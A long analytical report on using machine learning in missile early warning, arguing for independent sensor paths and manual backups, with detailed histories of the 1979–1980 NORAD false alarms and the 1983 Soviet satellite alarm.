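# Independent fallback paths and tested manual backups for AI-assisted missile early warning

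## How missile warning works and where AI enters it

An early-warning system is a network of sensors, processing centres, communications and command posts that detects missile launches and assesses whether they pose a threat. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first such systems during the Cold War, and China has since added its own infrared satellites and large radars. A nuclear-armed state wants its system to warn leaders of a real attack early enough for them to act and never to raise a false alarm, but these goals conflict.

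Software does much of the work between the sensor and the commander. In older systems, engineers wrote that software rule by rule. Newer systems may also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A learned component can sort more data than a room full of analysts, but it can also fail in ways that nobody would find by reading its code. Designers therefore have reason to build a second path to the sensor evidence that avoids the learned software, and a backup that trained people can run themselves. The functions that such a backup must replace depend on how a warning travels.

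### From the launch to the head of government

The American warning chain is the easiest to follow from public sources. A ballistic missile burns its engines only during the first few minutes of flight, called the boost phase, and the exhaust gives off intense infrared light. Satellites in the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect this light within minutes of liftoff, according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the system's predecessor, the 1970s-era Defense Support Program, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026).

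A satellite's detectors produce a stream of brightness readings, called signals. Software picks out points that stand out from the background, called detections, and then joins detections from successive scans into a track, the path of one moving object. People use "raw data" loosely for all three. This report uses "raw sensor data" more narrowly, to mean output that no learned component has yet filtered, classified or summarised. The term is only clear when the stage is named, as in "raw detections" or "raw tracks".

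Much of this processing happens on the ground. Space Operations Command announced that in September 2025 the 11th Space Warning Squadron, at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, accepted new mission data processing for its warning work. The processing is part of a ground system called Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE). Decision-support software later calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time to target, and checks the track against intelligence databases for signs of a false alarm. This description of the software comes from *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), an earlier primer from the same think tank.

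Radar detects the missile later, once it has climbed above the radar's horizon. Large ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom bounce radio pulses off the missile to track it through the long unpowered middle of its flight. The Space Force's Combat Forces Command accepted another, the Long Range Discrimination Radar, in December 2025.

Reports from both kinds of sensor reach several command posts, including the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, the Global Operations Center of Strategic Command in Omaha, and NORAD, the joint US–Canadian aerospace command. Duty officers there join a telephone conference, compare what their displays show, ask the sensor sites whether their equipment is working properly, and decide how much confidence to place in the report. The American procedure of the late Cold War had three levels: a routine comparison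 of displays, a threat assessment with more senior officers, and a missile attack conference that brought in the president. In India and Pakistan, as Saltini and colleagues note, the decision instead falls to collective bodies chaired by their prime ministers.

All of this has to happen while the missile is in flight. According to Cortino and Murphy, an intercontinental missile fired from land can reach the United States in less than thirty minutes. A submarine can fire from much closer, so the flight time depends on its distance from the target. An orbital calculation that ignores air resistance and the powered climb shows that a warhead on the most fuel-efficient arc takes about 30 minutes to cover 9,000 kilometres, 15 minutes to cover 3,000 and 12 minutes to cover 2,000. A flatter trajectory shortens the flight further. Detection and radar confirmation take up some of that time, so a conference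 on a submarine launch may have only a few minutes to tell an attack from a fault.

### Two kinds of evidence, three kinds of failure

Infrared sensors and radars tend to err for different reasons. Sunlight glinting off high cloud can resemble engine heat, but it returns no radar echo. Orbiting debris returns an echo but has no exhaust flame. Dual phenomenology takes advantage of this difference by confirming a launch through two different physical effects, usually infrared heat and radar reflection.

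Published accounts disagree about the stage of missile warning at which the American two-source rule applies. Richter and Tom write in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, an analysis of Chinese warning practice, that two information sources must confirm an incoming missile before the United States launches a retaliatory strike. Saltini and colleagues place the requirement much earlier, writing that the system triggers an alert only when two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. A designer needs to know which is right, because under Richter and Tom's account a report from one sensor can still start the officers' conference. The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit that account better, because they reached such conferences although no sensor had detected a launch.

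Requiring both satellite and radar to confirm a launch makes officers wait for the radar, and confirmation fails if either sensor fails. If each sensor independently missed one launch in a hundred, for example, about two in a hundred would go unconfirmed. Cruise missiles and bombers also give off little heat compared with a ballistic missile's plume, as Richter and Tom point out, so a satellite may not help to confirm them.

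A warning system can fail in three ways, and they call for different remedies:

- A **false alarm** is a report of an attack that is not happening.
- A **missed warning** is a real attack that the system does not report, or reports too late to matter.
- **Loss of service** leaves operators with nothing to read, because a link, a display or a processor has stopped.

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed warnings. A loss of service is usually obvious, so the crew know they need another source. When the system misses a launch, however, the screen looks the same as it does when there has been no launch, so the crew have no reason to check another source.

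Existing safeguards are also easiest to find for loss of service. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, reported that modern mobile ground stations for SBIRS were accepted in April 2025. They replace 1960s-era systems and can work in contested and degraded conditions. If an attack or a power failure disabled a fixed site, these stations could keep the warning data moving. They would help against a false alarm from faulty processing only if they ran different software, which cannot be determined from a general claim of resilience.

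### Why two sensors can still make one path

The primary path is the route from sensor to command post that operators normally rely on. In AI-assisted warning, it runs from satellites and radars through processing software with learned components to a display in the command post. An independent path is a second route from sensor to command post that avoids the learned components and shares as little else as possible with the primary path. A fallback is anything that continues the warning function when the primary path fails or its users stop trusting it. A manual backup is a fallback in which trained people interpret the data and issue the assessment, using simple tools and written procedures.

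A manual backup is not necessarily independent of the learned software. If a crew follows paper procedures but works from tracks that the software has already filtered, they will never plot a real launch that the filter removed. A second computer that runs conventional rule-based tracking on raw detections may be independent even though it is not manual.

When a satellite and a radar both feed one fusion program that gives the command post a single assessment, the system detects two different physical effects but has only one warning path. A bug, a bad update or a corrupted input in the fusion program is a common-cause failure, a single fault that makes two supposedly separate sources fail or give wrong results at once.

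A little arithmetic shows how much this costs. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let each sensor produce a false indication on one day in 1,000, independently of the other, so p = 0.001. Two sensors on fully separate paths will then agree on a false attack with probability p², or one day in a million, roughly once in 2,700 years. Now send both through a shared processor that, through a fault of its own, turns ordinary data into a confirmed attack on one day in 10,000, so c = 0.0001. The daily chance of a confirmed false alarm becomes

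P = c + (1 − c)p² ≈ 0.000101

which is about once in 27 years. Better sensors barely help. Even if p fell to zero, P could not fall below c. The second sensor still protects against mistakes in the first, but against the processor's mistakes it gives no protection.

Richter and Tom raise a similar concern from the operators' side. A fused verdict can make it harder to trace a detection back to the sensor that produced it, and an officer with only minutes to decide may rely on one high-confidence answer instead of waiting for two separate systems to agree. They also note that combining sensors reduces the effect of noise in any one of them and keeps the overall picture available if one drops out. A state can fuse its data and still require dual phenomenology, and they suggest that separate assessments for each type of sensor would be one sign that it does.

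American ground processing for missile-warning satellites is converging on one system, FORGE. Space Operations Command describes it as the basis for SBIRS and for its successors in geosynchronous, polar, medium and low orbits. Airforce Technology's *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme* reports that Kratos, the contractor for the ground segment of new medium-orbit warning satellites, is also integrating its system with FORGE. This makes engineering sense because one system is cheaper to maintain and a missile is easier to follow from several angles. But agreement among five satellites is no check on a fault in the FORGE software they share. These are all infrared satellites, so the convergence need not affect the radars. A reviewer would have to establish how far radar reports travel through separate software before the officers compare them with the satellite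 reports.

### Filtering false tracks

One reason to use learned software is the volume of data. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to the Space Systems Command article *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). Those figures imply about five real launches a month and more than 200 false tracks a day. Operators have to clear these tracks, which are far below the level of a false alarm that reaches a head of government. More sensitive sensors make the problem worse because they pick up more things that are not missiles. Crews who dismiss 200 false tracks every day are under some pressure to dismiss the next one too, so a good filter could reduce missed warnings as well as workload.

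In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) writes that software that looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings could also help operators recognise a warning caused by faulty equipment, a use that bears directly on past accidents. She cautions that detecting a launch is a narrower task than judging whether it is an attack, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

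The best-documented attempt at a learned filter is Northrop Grumman's False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning. Its algorithms compare dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, to sort real events from false ones. Sodders writes that in a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks, the method could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real event. Based on the monthly figures above, that would leave about 40 false tracks a day.

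That result is promising, but the strength of the claim "without discarding a real event" depends on how many of the tracks were real, which Sodders does not say. If the sample had the same mix as daily operations, it held only about 83 real launches. Zero misses in 83 trials is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true miss rate as high as 3.5 per cent. If the sample held many more real launches, the result would support a much stronger claim. Past launches are also weak evidence of how the system would handle a missile type absent from its training data. In Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024), Northrop's John Stengel acknowledged the need to keep adding new weapons to the training scenarios.

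The two accounts also leave unclear what the operator sees. Stengel describes software that marks a track as doubtful but still shows it to a person, who decides. Sodders describes the aim as greatly reducing the number of false events that reach operators. A mistake by the filter takes up some of the operator's attention if doubtful tracks stay on the screen, but it can hide a launch if they are removed.

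Sodders expected the software to receive operational acceptance by early 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the start of operational use. There is no known public confirmation that it entered service. In November 2026, Agahi still cited it only as something Northrop was developing in 2024. It may be running today, or the Space Force may have folded it into another programme or dropped it. Its development indicates what the Space Force wanted, but is poor evidence of what crews now use.

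### Classifying, fusing and summarising

The clearest claim that AI is now used further down the chain comes from a vendor. In *Firefly's SciTec Achieves Operational Milestone for U.S. Space Force FORGE System*, an October 2026 press release from Firefly Aerospace, the president of its subsidiary SciTec says the company uses AI and machine learning to take in and process data from satellites in all orbits in real time. SciTec holds a $259 million contract for FORGE mission software that turns raw infrared data into usable reports, so if the statement is accurate, learned components are already part of the primary path. However, this is a company's description of its own product, and it does not specify which steps are learned or whether a crew could do the job with those steps switched off.

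The use of AI to classify launches looks less advanced. A Space Force project on machine learning for detecting, tracking and characterising infrared events was still under evaluation, according to a review of 2024 by NSTXL, an organisation that manages defence prototype contracts.

A far broader kind of fusion is still only a proposal. The most detailed public specification is *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a solicitation from the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms. Bids closed on 24 September 2026. DIU wants software that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The software must handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal conditions and bursts of about 5 gigabytes a minute,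 at least 160 times as much. It must display new data within five seconds of arrival, preferably two.

The time limit covers the interval from the arrival of data to its display and does not restrict the time for human judgement. DIU asks for alerts with confidence scores that can support an analyst in the loop, who reviews each one; a human on the loop, who supervises and can step in; or automated workflows. It also asks for a visual display for operators and a machine-to-machine connection to drive automated command and control. In an automated workflow, another program could act on an alert before anyone had read it.

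DIU requires transparent reasoning and data provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from. Both would help an officer find out which sensor lay behind an alert. They would not give that officer an independent path, because the record would come from the same software whose output was in doubt. The requirements include no route to the sensor data that bypasses the product. They also do not mention nuclear warning by name, and Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places the project in the context of missile defence, where overworked operators have to ration scarce interceptors. Software bought for that purpose could still come to be used for nuclear warning, since many American command systems serve both conventional and nuclear missions.

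Summarising warning data for commanders is the least settled use of AI. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to synthesise the data and recommend courses of action within moments, with people making the final decision. They infer this from official statements and research reports. A summary also leaves its reader further from the evidence than any other step in the chain. An officer can question a track by asking for its detections, but a summary may not show which tracks it is based on.

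### What is public about American, Chinese and Russian use

Even for the United States, public information is patchy, and specialists interpret it differently. Saltini and colleagues consider it highly likely that advanced AI is already being integrated into nuclear command, control and communications. They note that in 2025 the head of Strategic Command called AI "central" to modernising these systems, and they cite agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic tested models with the US nuclear laboratories and the agency that oversees them. The agreements are weak evidence of AI entering missile warning, since they concern research and risk evaluation and have no stated link to warning. In an interview with War on the Rocks, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that AI in nuclear operations is for now "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Agahi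 describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the incoming data. These views are compatible if learned software is entering through satellite data processing, which serves many missions, and not through programmes labelled nuclear. Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that significant portions of the architecture remain classified and that they have had to rely on inference.

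The open evidence on China is mostly research papers. Researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army have published studies on machine-learning fusion for recognising ballistic missiles, and Richter and Tom find several Chinese analysts hopeful that AI can separate real alarms from false ones without slowing the response. They also cite a 2018 review of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, in which the writers worried mainly about false negatives, or missed warnings. American military analysts did not share that emphasis. Richter and Tom infer from this that China probably lacks robust dual phenomenology, but concede that no outsider can be highly confident. Their caution is warranted, because a journal article on a fusion method shows interest but is weak evidence of what runs in a warning centre. The 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi on human control concerns the decision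 to use nuclear weapons and does not mention the software behind a warning, so it does not resolve this uncertainty.

Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's system as similar to the American one in scale and age, with hundreds of ground, space and airborne nodes under a single decision-maker. That does not show whether any of its warning software uses machine learning, because new software can be added to old hardware. The Space Force, for example, planned to insert Northrop's filter into SBIRS, which was already in service, without disturbing its existing processing algorithms.

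## What earlier warning failures showed about relying on one processing system

American missile warning in 1979 and 1980 used no machine learning, but most of its data passed through one computer system. Faults in that system put false warnings of Soviet attacks on commanders' screens four times in seven months. A Soviet satellite system also raised a false alarm in 1983. Congress and the Pentagon investigated the American cases in unusual detail, and their findings show which checks exposed each error and how far the military had responded by then.

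### Four command posts and one computer system

The system, called 427M, ran inside NORAD's underground complex at Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), divides it into three segments for communications, processing warning data and tracking objects in space. The communications segment, which GAO considered the most critical element of the system, carried every message into and out of the mountain. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had required NORAD to use standard command computers that were poorly suited to processing data as it arrived. According to GAO's summary of its reviews, the Air Force accepted the deficient system in September 1979, about two months before the first of these alarms.

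Other command posts had a source of warning data besides NORAD. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the alarms for the Armed Services Committee. According to their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), infrared satellites and PAVE PAWS, a pair of coastal radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four main posts. These were NORAD; Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate in Maryland. NORAD also sent the other three its own analysis, so their officers had two separate computations of a submarine attack, one from data straight from the sensors and one from data that had passed through NORAD's computers.

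The direct feeds left out some radars, whose data went only to NORAD. These included the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), the northern radars that would confirm an attack by land-based missiles. For those radars, the other posts saw only what NORAD's computers sent them and had nothing to compare it with.

Officers at the four posts conferred by telephone more than four times a day in 1979. They held 1,544 routine missile display conferences that year and another 78 to evaluate detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 for possible threats. The next level up was a threat assessment conference, which also started measures to help forces survive an attack.

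Hart and Goldwater list four threat assessment conferences in those 18 months. The first was on 3 October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The second was over the false attack of 9 November. The third was on 15 March 1980, when one of four missiles in a Soviet submarine exercise appeared to be on a path that could reach the United States. The fourth was on 3 June. GAO lists a fifth, on 6 June, but Hart and Goldwater's count is probably right. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, mentions only a display conference that day. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a reconstruction from declassified papers, also treats GAO's entry as a mistake. GAO made at least one other error about these events.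 It blamed Mount Hebo for the March alarm, though its own list puts that radar's error in October.

Two of the four threat conferences on the Senate list began with a processing fault. Yet NORAD estimated that its computers and communications equipment sent out false information only two or three times a year, while sensors prompted thousands of conferences. The estimate is uncertain because nobody kept records of such faults before June 1980, and four conferences are a very small sample. A plausible reason for the imbalance is that a sensor error usually involves one object, whereas a faulty processor can generate false data showing a whole raid.

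### 9 November 1979: simulated data on live screens

On 9 November 1979, a simulated full-scale Soviet attack appeared on the displays at all four command posts. NORAD had been testing software on the 427M computers, and the test data had entered the live warning system. Press reports at the time blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, calls that a distortion, because nobody ever explained how the simulation crossed into the regular displays. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and in March 1980 he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

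NORAD officials had recognised the danger of testing on live computers and had recommended a separate test computer, but their superiors had rejected the recommendation for lack of funds.

The false warning looked like a real attack because it came from a simulation. David Wright, formerly of the Union of Concerned Scientists, writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president. A direct check with the radar sites, whose crews could see no attack, exposed the error. *Defensive Watch* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1985), written by an Air Force officer, says NORAD recognised and corrected the error in three minutes. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought a false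 warning very likely almost from the start.

The alarm may have come close to reaching President Carter. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates recounts that William Odom woke his boss, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a call reporting 250 Soviet missiles. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

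Accounts disagree about when this call happened. The National Security Archive places it on 9 November, which fits Gates's mention of exercise tapes. Wright (2016), in *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, place it on 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 resembles the output of the June fault, which turned zeros into 2s, but the figure of 250 does not. The memory of another call may have added to the confusion. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* is about a false report of a missile launched off Oregon, which sounds like the Mount Hebo alarm.

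On 14 November, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter about the alarm, calling the error "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was particularly worried by press reports that top American leaders had not known about the warning at the time.

NORAD then got separate test computers at the Off-Site Test Facility in Colorado Springs, which cost $16 million and began work on 29 September 1980. The facility reproduced the functions of the 427M system on machines with no electrical connection to Cheyenne Mountain. Hart and Goldwater note that officials granted the approvals in less than two months, instead of the usual 12 to 18. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur, since NORAD no longer tested software on the live system. The facility removed one way for false data to enter the shared computers, but it did not give commanders a way to bypass those computers when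 something else went wrong.

### 3 June 1980: a chip that wrote 2s

The next fault was in a communications multiplexer, a small computer that turned the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for other command posts. To show that its lines were working, NORAD continuously sent these posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning. The fields for the number of missiles normally held zeros, but a faulty chip in the multiplexer replaced some of the zeros with 2s. A field reading 000 could become 002 or 200. The affected fields and the command posts that received them varied at random.

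An early sign of the problem came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the alternate command center's briefly showed 9,000. Nobody convened a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation. Podvig points out that the faulty chip does not quite explain the 9,000 figure, which contains no 2s.

On 3 June the false data lasted much longer. The sources differ by a minute or so and use different time zones. Podvig's reconstruction, in US Eastern time, runs as follows:

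- **02:25.** SAC's display shows two submarine-launched missiles, and 200 eighteen seconds later.
- **02:27.** SAC orders its bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines.
- **02:29.** The display has cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard.
- **02:31.** SAC's display shows 2,020 land-based missiles, supposedly detected by BMEWS.
- **02:37.** The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine-launched missiles.
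- **02:39.** The Pentagon duty officer convenes a missile display conference. Soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles appear, all marked as having already landed.
- **02:49.** The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference.
- **02:51.** Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off.
- **02:54.** NORAD formally reports that there is no attack.
- **02:57.** The conference ends, and SAC ends its alert a minute later.

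Hart and Goldwater write that Pacific Command's aircraft took off after NORAD's final assessment. The aircraft stayed up for several hours, according to a command history that the National Security Archive cites. The president's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off.

Air Force personnel told the senators' staff that every post had concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing very different things. Officers could check the sensors because the satellites and PAVE PAWS reported to them directly. Brown told Carter that the sensor indications were on the same boards as the computer output, so the duty officers had suspected a false alarm from the start.

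NORAD also had a separate route. Its own displays did not receive their data through the multiplexer, so they never showed the false attack, and NORAD could confirm that the sensors were not detecting one. But NORAD could not see what it was transmitting to the other posts, so when SAC telephoned about the missiles on its screen, NORAD's officers had no view of them. The independent display let NORAD judge correctly whether an attack was under way, but it also hid the fault from NORAD.

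The bomber crews started their engines despite the direct evidence. SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert them on any indication of attack and could do so without waiting for a conference. Brown explained that SAC took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because the aircraft had so little time to escape.

### 6 June 1980: reproducing the fault

NORAD responded with a software change that was supposed to catch the error before a false message went out. It also returned its computers to their 3 June configuration, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source.

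The error reappeared on 6 June. The software change failed to catch it, and because the configuration was still connected to the other command posts, false warnings reached them again. SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. A few seconds later the Pentagon's display showed six and the alternate center's showed 2,020. SAC's crews went back to their aircraft and started the engines.

The conference went better this time. The Pentagon convened it two minutes after the first false display, NORAD immediately reported no confidence in the data, and nobody escalated it to a threat assessment. SAC still took 17 minutes to end its alert. Podvig finds SAC's response hard to justify because everyone already knew that day that the system was producing false messages.

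NORAD had now twice caused an alarm by running a test on equipment that served live users. The test data came from a simulation in November and, in June, from a real fault that engineers were trying to study. The Off-Site Test Facility was still under construction.

Investigators settled on the chip as the cause, but with less certainty than the popular story of a 46-cent part suggests. In mid-June the Pentagon's task force still called it the most likely cause, and in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the circuit fail again. Hart and Goldwater list a later Ford Aerospace analysis that identified the chip as the cause. The delay matters for fallback planning because NORAD needed another way to work during the weeks when nobody was sure what had broken.

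### The backup computer and the new rules

After the 6 June alarm, NORAD switched to the Mission Essential Backup Unit, a standby computer in Cheyenne Mountain, and ran it as its main warning computer. Brown told Carter that it used "completely different hardware and software" and avoided the faulty equipment. All the command posts would receive the same information. NORAD would keep the displays essential to its mission but lose some that helped with detailed attack assessment.

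This was a sensible trade for a fallback, because the unit could support the most important judgement, whether an attack was under way, without reproducing every function of the machine it replaced. It was also a good example of design diversity, the use of different methods or equipment so that two paths are less likely to fail together. But although the unit was available as a standby throughout both June alarms, it shortened neither, because NORAD switched to it only after the second had ended.

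The backup unit may also have been less independent than Brown's description implies. Hart and Goldwater list a planned bypass that would carry critical warning data to both the main computer and the backup unit if the communications segment failed. The bypass would be of little use unless both computers normally received their data through that segment. If so, a failure there could have left both with nothing to process, however different their hardware and software. NORAD planned an interim bypass for April 1981 and a permanent one for March 1983.

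NORAD made several other changes in the meantime:

- It stopped using the format of an attack warning to check its lines. The new message reported only the state of the circuit.
- It added a display of what it was sending to the other posts, and an alarm for any outgoing message that reported attacking missiles.
- It added software to confirm that each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it, along with a cyclic redundancy check, a short code computed from a message that lets the receiver detect later corruption.
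- It joined the command posts by voice circuits that stayed open, so that officers could identify a false display quickly.

The message check and the redundancy check covered different faults. If a chip alters a message before the computer calculates its redundancy code, the code will match the altered message and the receiver will find nothing wrong. The message check would catch that error by comparing the message with the original data. Neither check would have caught the simulated attack of November, because NORAD's computers had passed it on unaltered.

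SAC's new rule applied more widely. Its duty officer had previously alerted the bombers on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, he now had to first compare the data arriving directly from the sensors with the data from NORAD. The direct feeds, which had mainly helped explain false alarms afterwards, thus became part of the decision to act. The comparison was still weakest for land-based missiles because the BMEWS radars did not report directly to SAC. Hart and Goldwater do not say when the officer could skip the comparison.

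### 26 September 1983: the Soviet satellite alarm

The Soviet case is more famous, but the evidence for it is much thinner. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, warns that almost no documents on Soviet accidents exist and that most of what outsiders know comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is still fairly confident about the outline. On the night of 26 September, the satellite part of the Soviet warning system reported several missiles launched from the United States. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation of a launch, judged the alarm false and told the command center above him.

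The details are less certain. Sweeney (2022), in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*, says the system reported five missiles, one after another, and cites a 1999 Washington Post article. That account and Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm rest largely on his own recollection. He remembered thinking that the United States would not start a nuclear war with so few missiles. The usual explanation for the fault is that sunlight reflecting off high cloud looked like engine exhaust. This is plausible, but no published Soviet investigation supports it.

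It is also unclear what the alarm triggered. Podvig thinks the system may have sent some kinds of alarm to the General Staff automatically, leaving lower command posts to evaluate them afterwards. If so, Petrov's call would have corrected a warning already on its way. Even then, Soviet procedure did not allow for an immediate launch. The leadership could first issue a preliminary command, which made it technically possible to transmit a launch order, and would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before ordering a launch. Podvig's account therefore weakens the claim that Petrov alone prevented a war, though it leaves open the possibility of a preliminary command, for which he thinks the threshold was not prohibitively high.

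The Soviet alarm of 1983 required a different kind of fallback from the American alarms of 1979 and 1980. The American errors arose in processing, after the sensors had reported correctly, so a direct line to the sensors was enough to show whether an attack was under way. In 1983 the satellite system had classified something harmless as a launch, and a second screen showing the same classification would have repeated the mistake. Petrov needed evidence from before the classification, so he looked for visual confirmation. Radar could offer a separate physical check, but the Soviet Union had no forward radars to provide it early.

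Public accounts contain little about any technical changes. A semi-official Russian history mentions a stern conversation between the defence minister and the system's chief designer.

### What remained unfixed in 1985

By the mid-1980s, the Air Force described NORAD's computers as reliable. An officer wrote in Air & Space Forces Magazine in February 1985 that the system had passed an exhaustive test in November 1980 and had "performed flawlessly since". That September, the head of GAO told a House subcommittee that NORAD had dealt with the deficiencies behind the earlier alarms, but that "false events have not stopped" (Bowsher, 1985, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*). He gave no details in the public hearing. The two claims are easier to reconcile if these events were minor. The nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair, whom the National Security Archive cites, wrote that warning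 failures continued after 1980 without triggering alerts.

Bowsher did confirm that NORAD had made one clear improvement by adding redundant systems that could bypass the entire 427M system, so a failure in the communications segment could no longer disable everything. Like the earlier backup unit, these systems could do less than the 427M.

Another weakness relevant to SAC's new rule was that NORAD and the other three command posts used different hardware and software and did not process data identically. The two systems could give different assessments of the same attack even when both were working as designed. The Air Force had recognised this problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained in 1985. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1986) adds that such a disagreement could cause momentary confusion about the size of an attack. Even with a rule for handling conflicting data, an officer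 comparing the two assessments would first have to know which differences were normal.

The Pentagon planned to remove the false disagreements by giving all four posts a standard processing system, but this would also remove much of the diversity that made comparing their results worthwhile. It is probably better to keep the programs different and resolve the unexplained differences one by one, although by 1985 the Air Force had spent five years doing that and was only halfway through.

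Repairs to the 427M were slow because missile warning, air defence and staff support ran on the same processor through interlinked software. The Air Force reported in 1984 that many software changes took 18 to 24 months. Some computers that controlled the warning displays were so old that their manufacturer no longer supplied parts, and NORAD had to make its own. Electrical power was also a shared weakness. When the commercial supply failed, the system could be without power for five or six minutes until a second source took over. Five minutes could be most of the available warning time against a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast. Bowsher expected an uninterruptible supply to be ready in November 1985.

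In 1982 the Pentagon promised to replace the computers by 1987, but by 1985 the date had slipped to 1992 at the earliest. GAO's *Attack Warning* (1989) found that after almost eight years of work, no phase of the five modernisation programmes was operational. The stopgaps of 1980 and the reduced-capability bypasses therefore had to stay in use for most of a decade.

### Did the human part work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the machines had produced false information in the June alarms, but "the human part correctly evaluated it and prevented any irrevocable reaction". This is largely true. Every command post recognised the errors within minutes, no SAC bomber left its parking place in June, and nobody convened the missile attack conference that would have brought in the president. Starting the bombers' engines was reversible, and the senators considered it prudent.

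The June data, however, were easy to doubt because the screen showed 200 missiles, cleared, showed 2,020 and then reported that another 220 had already landed. Two of the officers' three reasons for dismissing the alarm depended on this disorder. If the fault had sent the same believable attack to every post, only the absence of sensor detections would have counted against it. The November 1979 false alarm is a better test because the simulated attack was coherent, and the direct call to the radar sites was what mattered. Podvig asks readers to imagine the June screens replaced by a situation assessment from a sophisticated AI system. He argues that a telephone call to NORAD might not help if NORAD's own officers did not know how the assessment had been generated.

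Low tension is a weak explanation for why officers doubted the false alarms. Wright credits it with encouraging scepticism in November 1979, although the National Security Archive describes relations as already strained by then. Officers also dismissed the alarms of June 1980, which followed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and those of autumn 1983, which was among the tensest periods of the Cold War. The Archive summarises a narrower criticism from the political scientist Scott Sagan, which is harder to answer. He argues that in a crisis, anxious officials might have gone further before the correction arrived, for example by launching the bombers.

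Timing was part of the luck in earlier false alarms. Wright notes that the Soviet Union was testing 50 to 60 missiles a year in the early 1980s and asks what would have happened if a real launch had coincided with a false alarm. Even one genuine detection would have deprived officers of their best evidence that the alarm was false, which was that the sensors showed nothing at all. If launches came at random, the chance of at least one in a given half-hour was only about one in 320. But exercises and crises don't come at random, and a state is most likely to move its forces when its opponent is already worried.

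The officers' correct judgement also influenced events less than the senators' phrase suggests. On 3 June, the Pentagon duty officer convened the threat assessment conference after all the posts had concluded that the data were false. Hart and Goldwater explain this as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig calls that explanation "way too generous", and he has a point, since the conference caused Pacific Command to launch its airborne post. He blames checklists that gave officers no way to declare that they did not trust the display.

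All of these cases were false alarms, which are only one kind of warning failure, so they cannot show whether the same people would have believed a real warning. Hart and Goldwater raised this concern when they asked whether controllers could have dealt with an attack that began with stray and erroneous data. Brown was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one. A crew that learns to dismiss the main display whenever the direct feed is blank will be right almost every time, but it could miss an attack if the direct feed has failed.

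The table compares the four alarms that led to an alert or a report up the chain of command.

| Alarm | What failed | What exposed the error | What the alarm had set in motion | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
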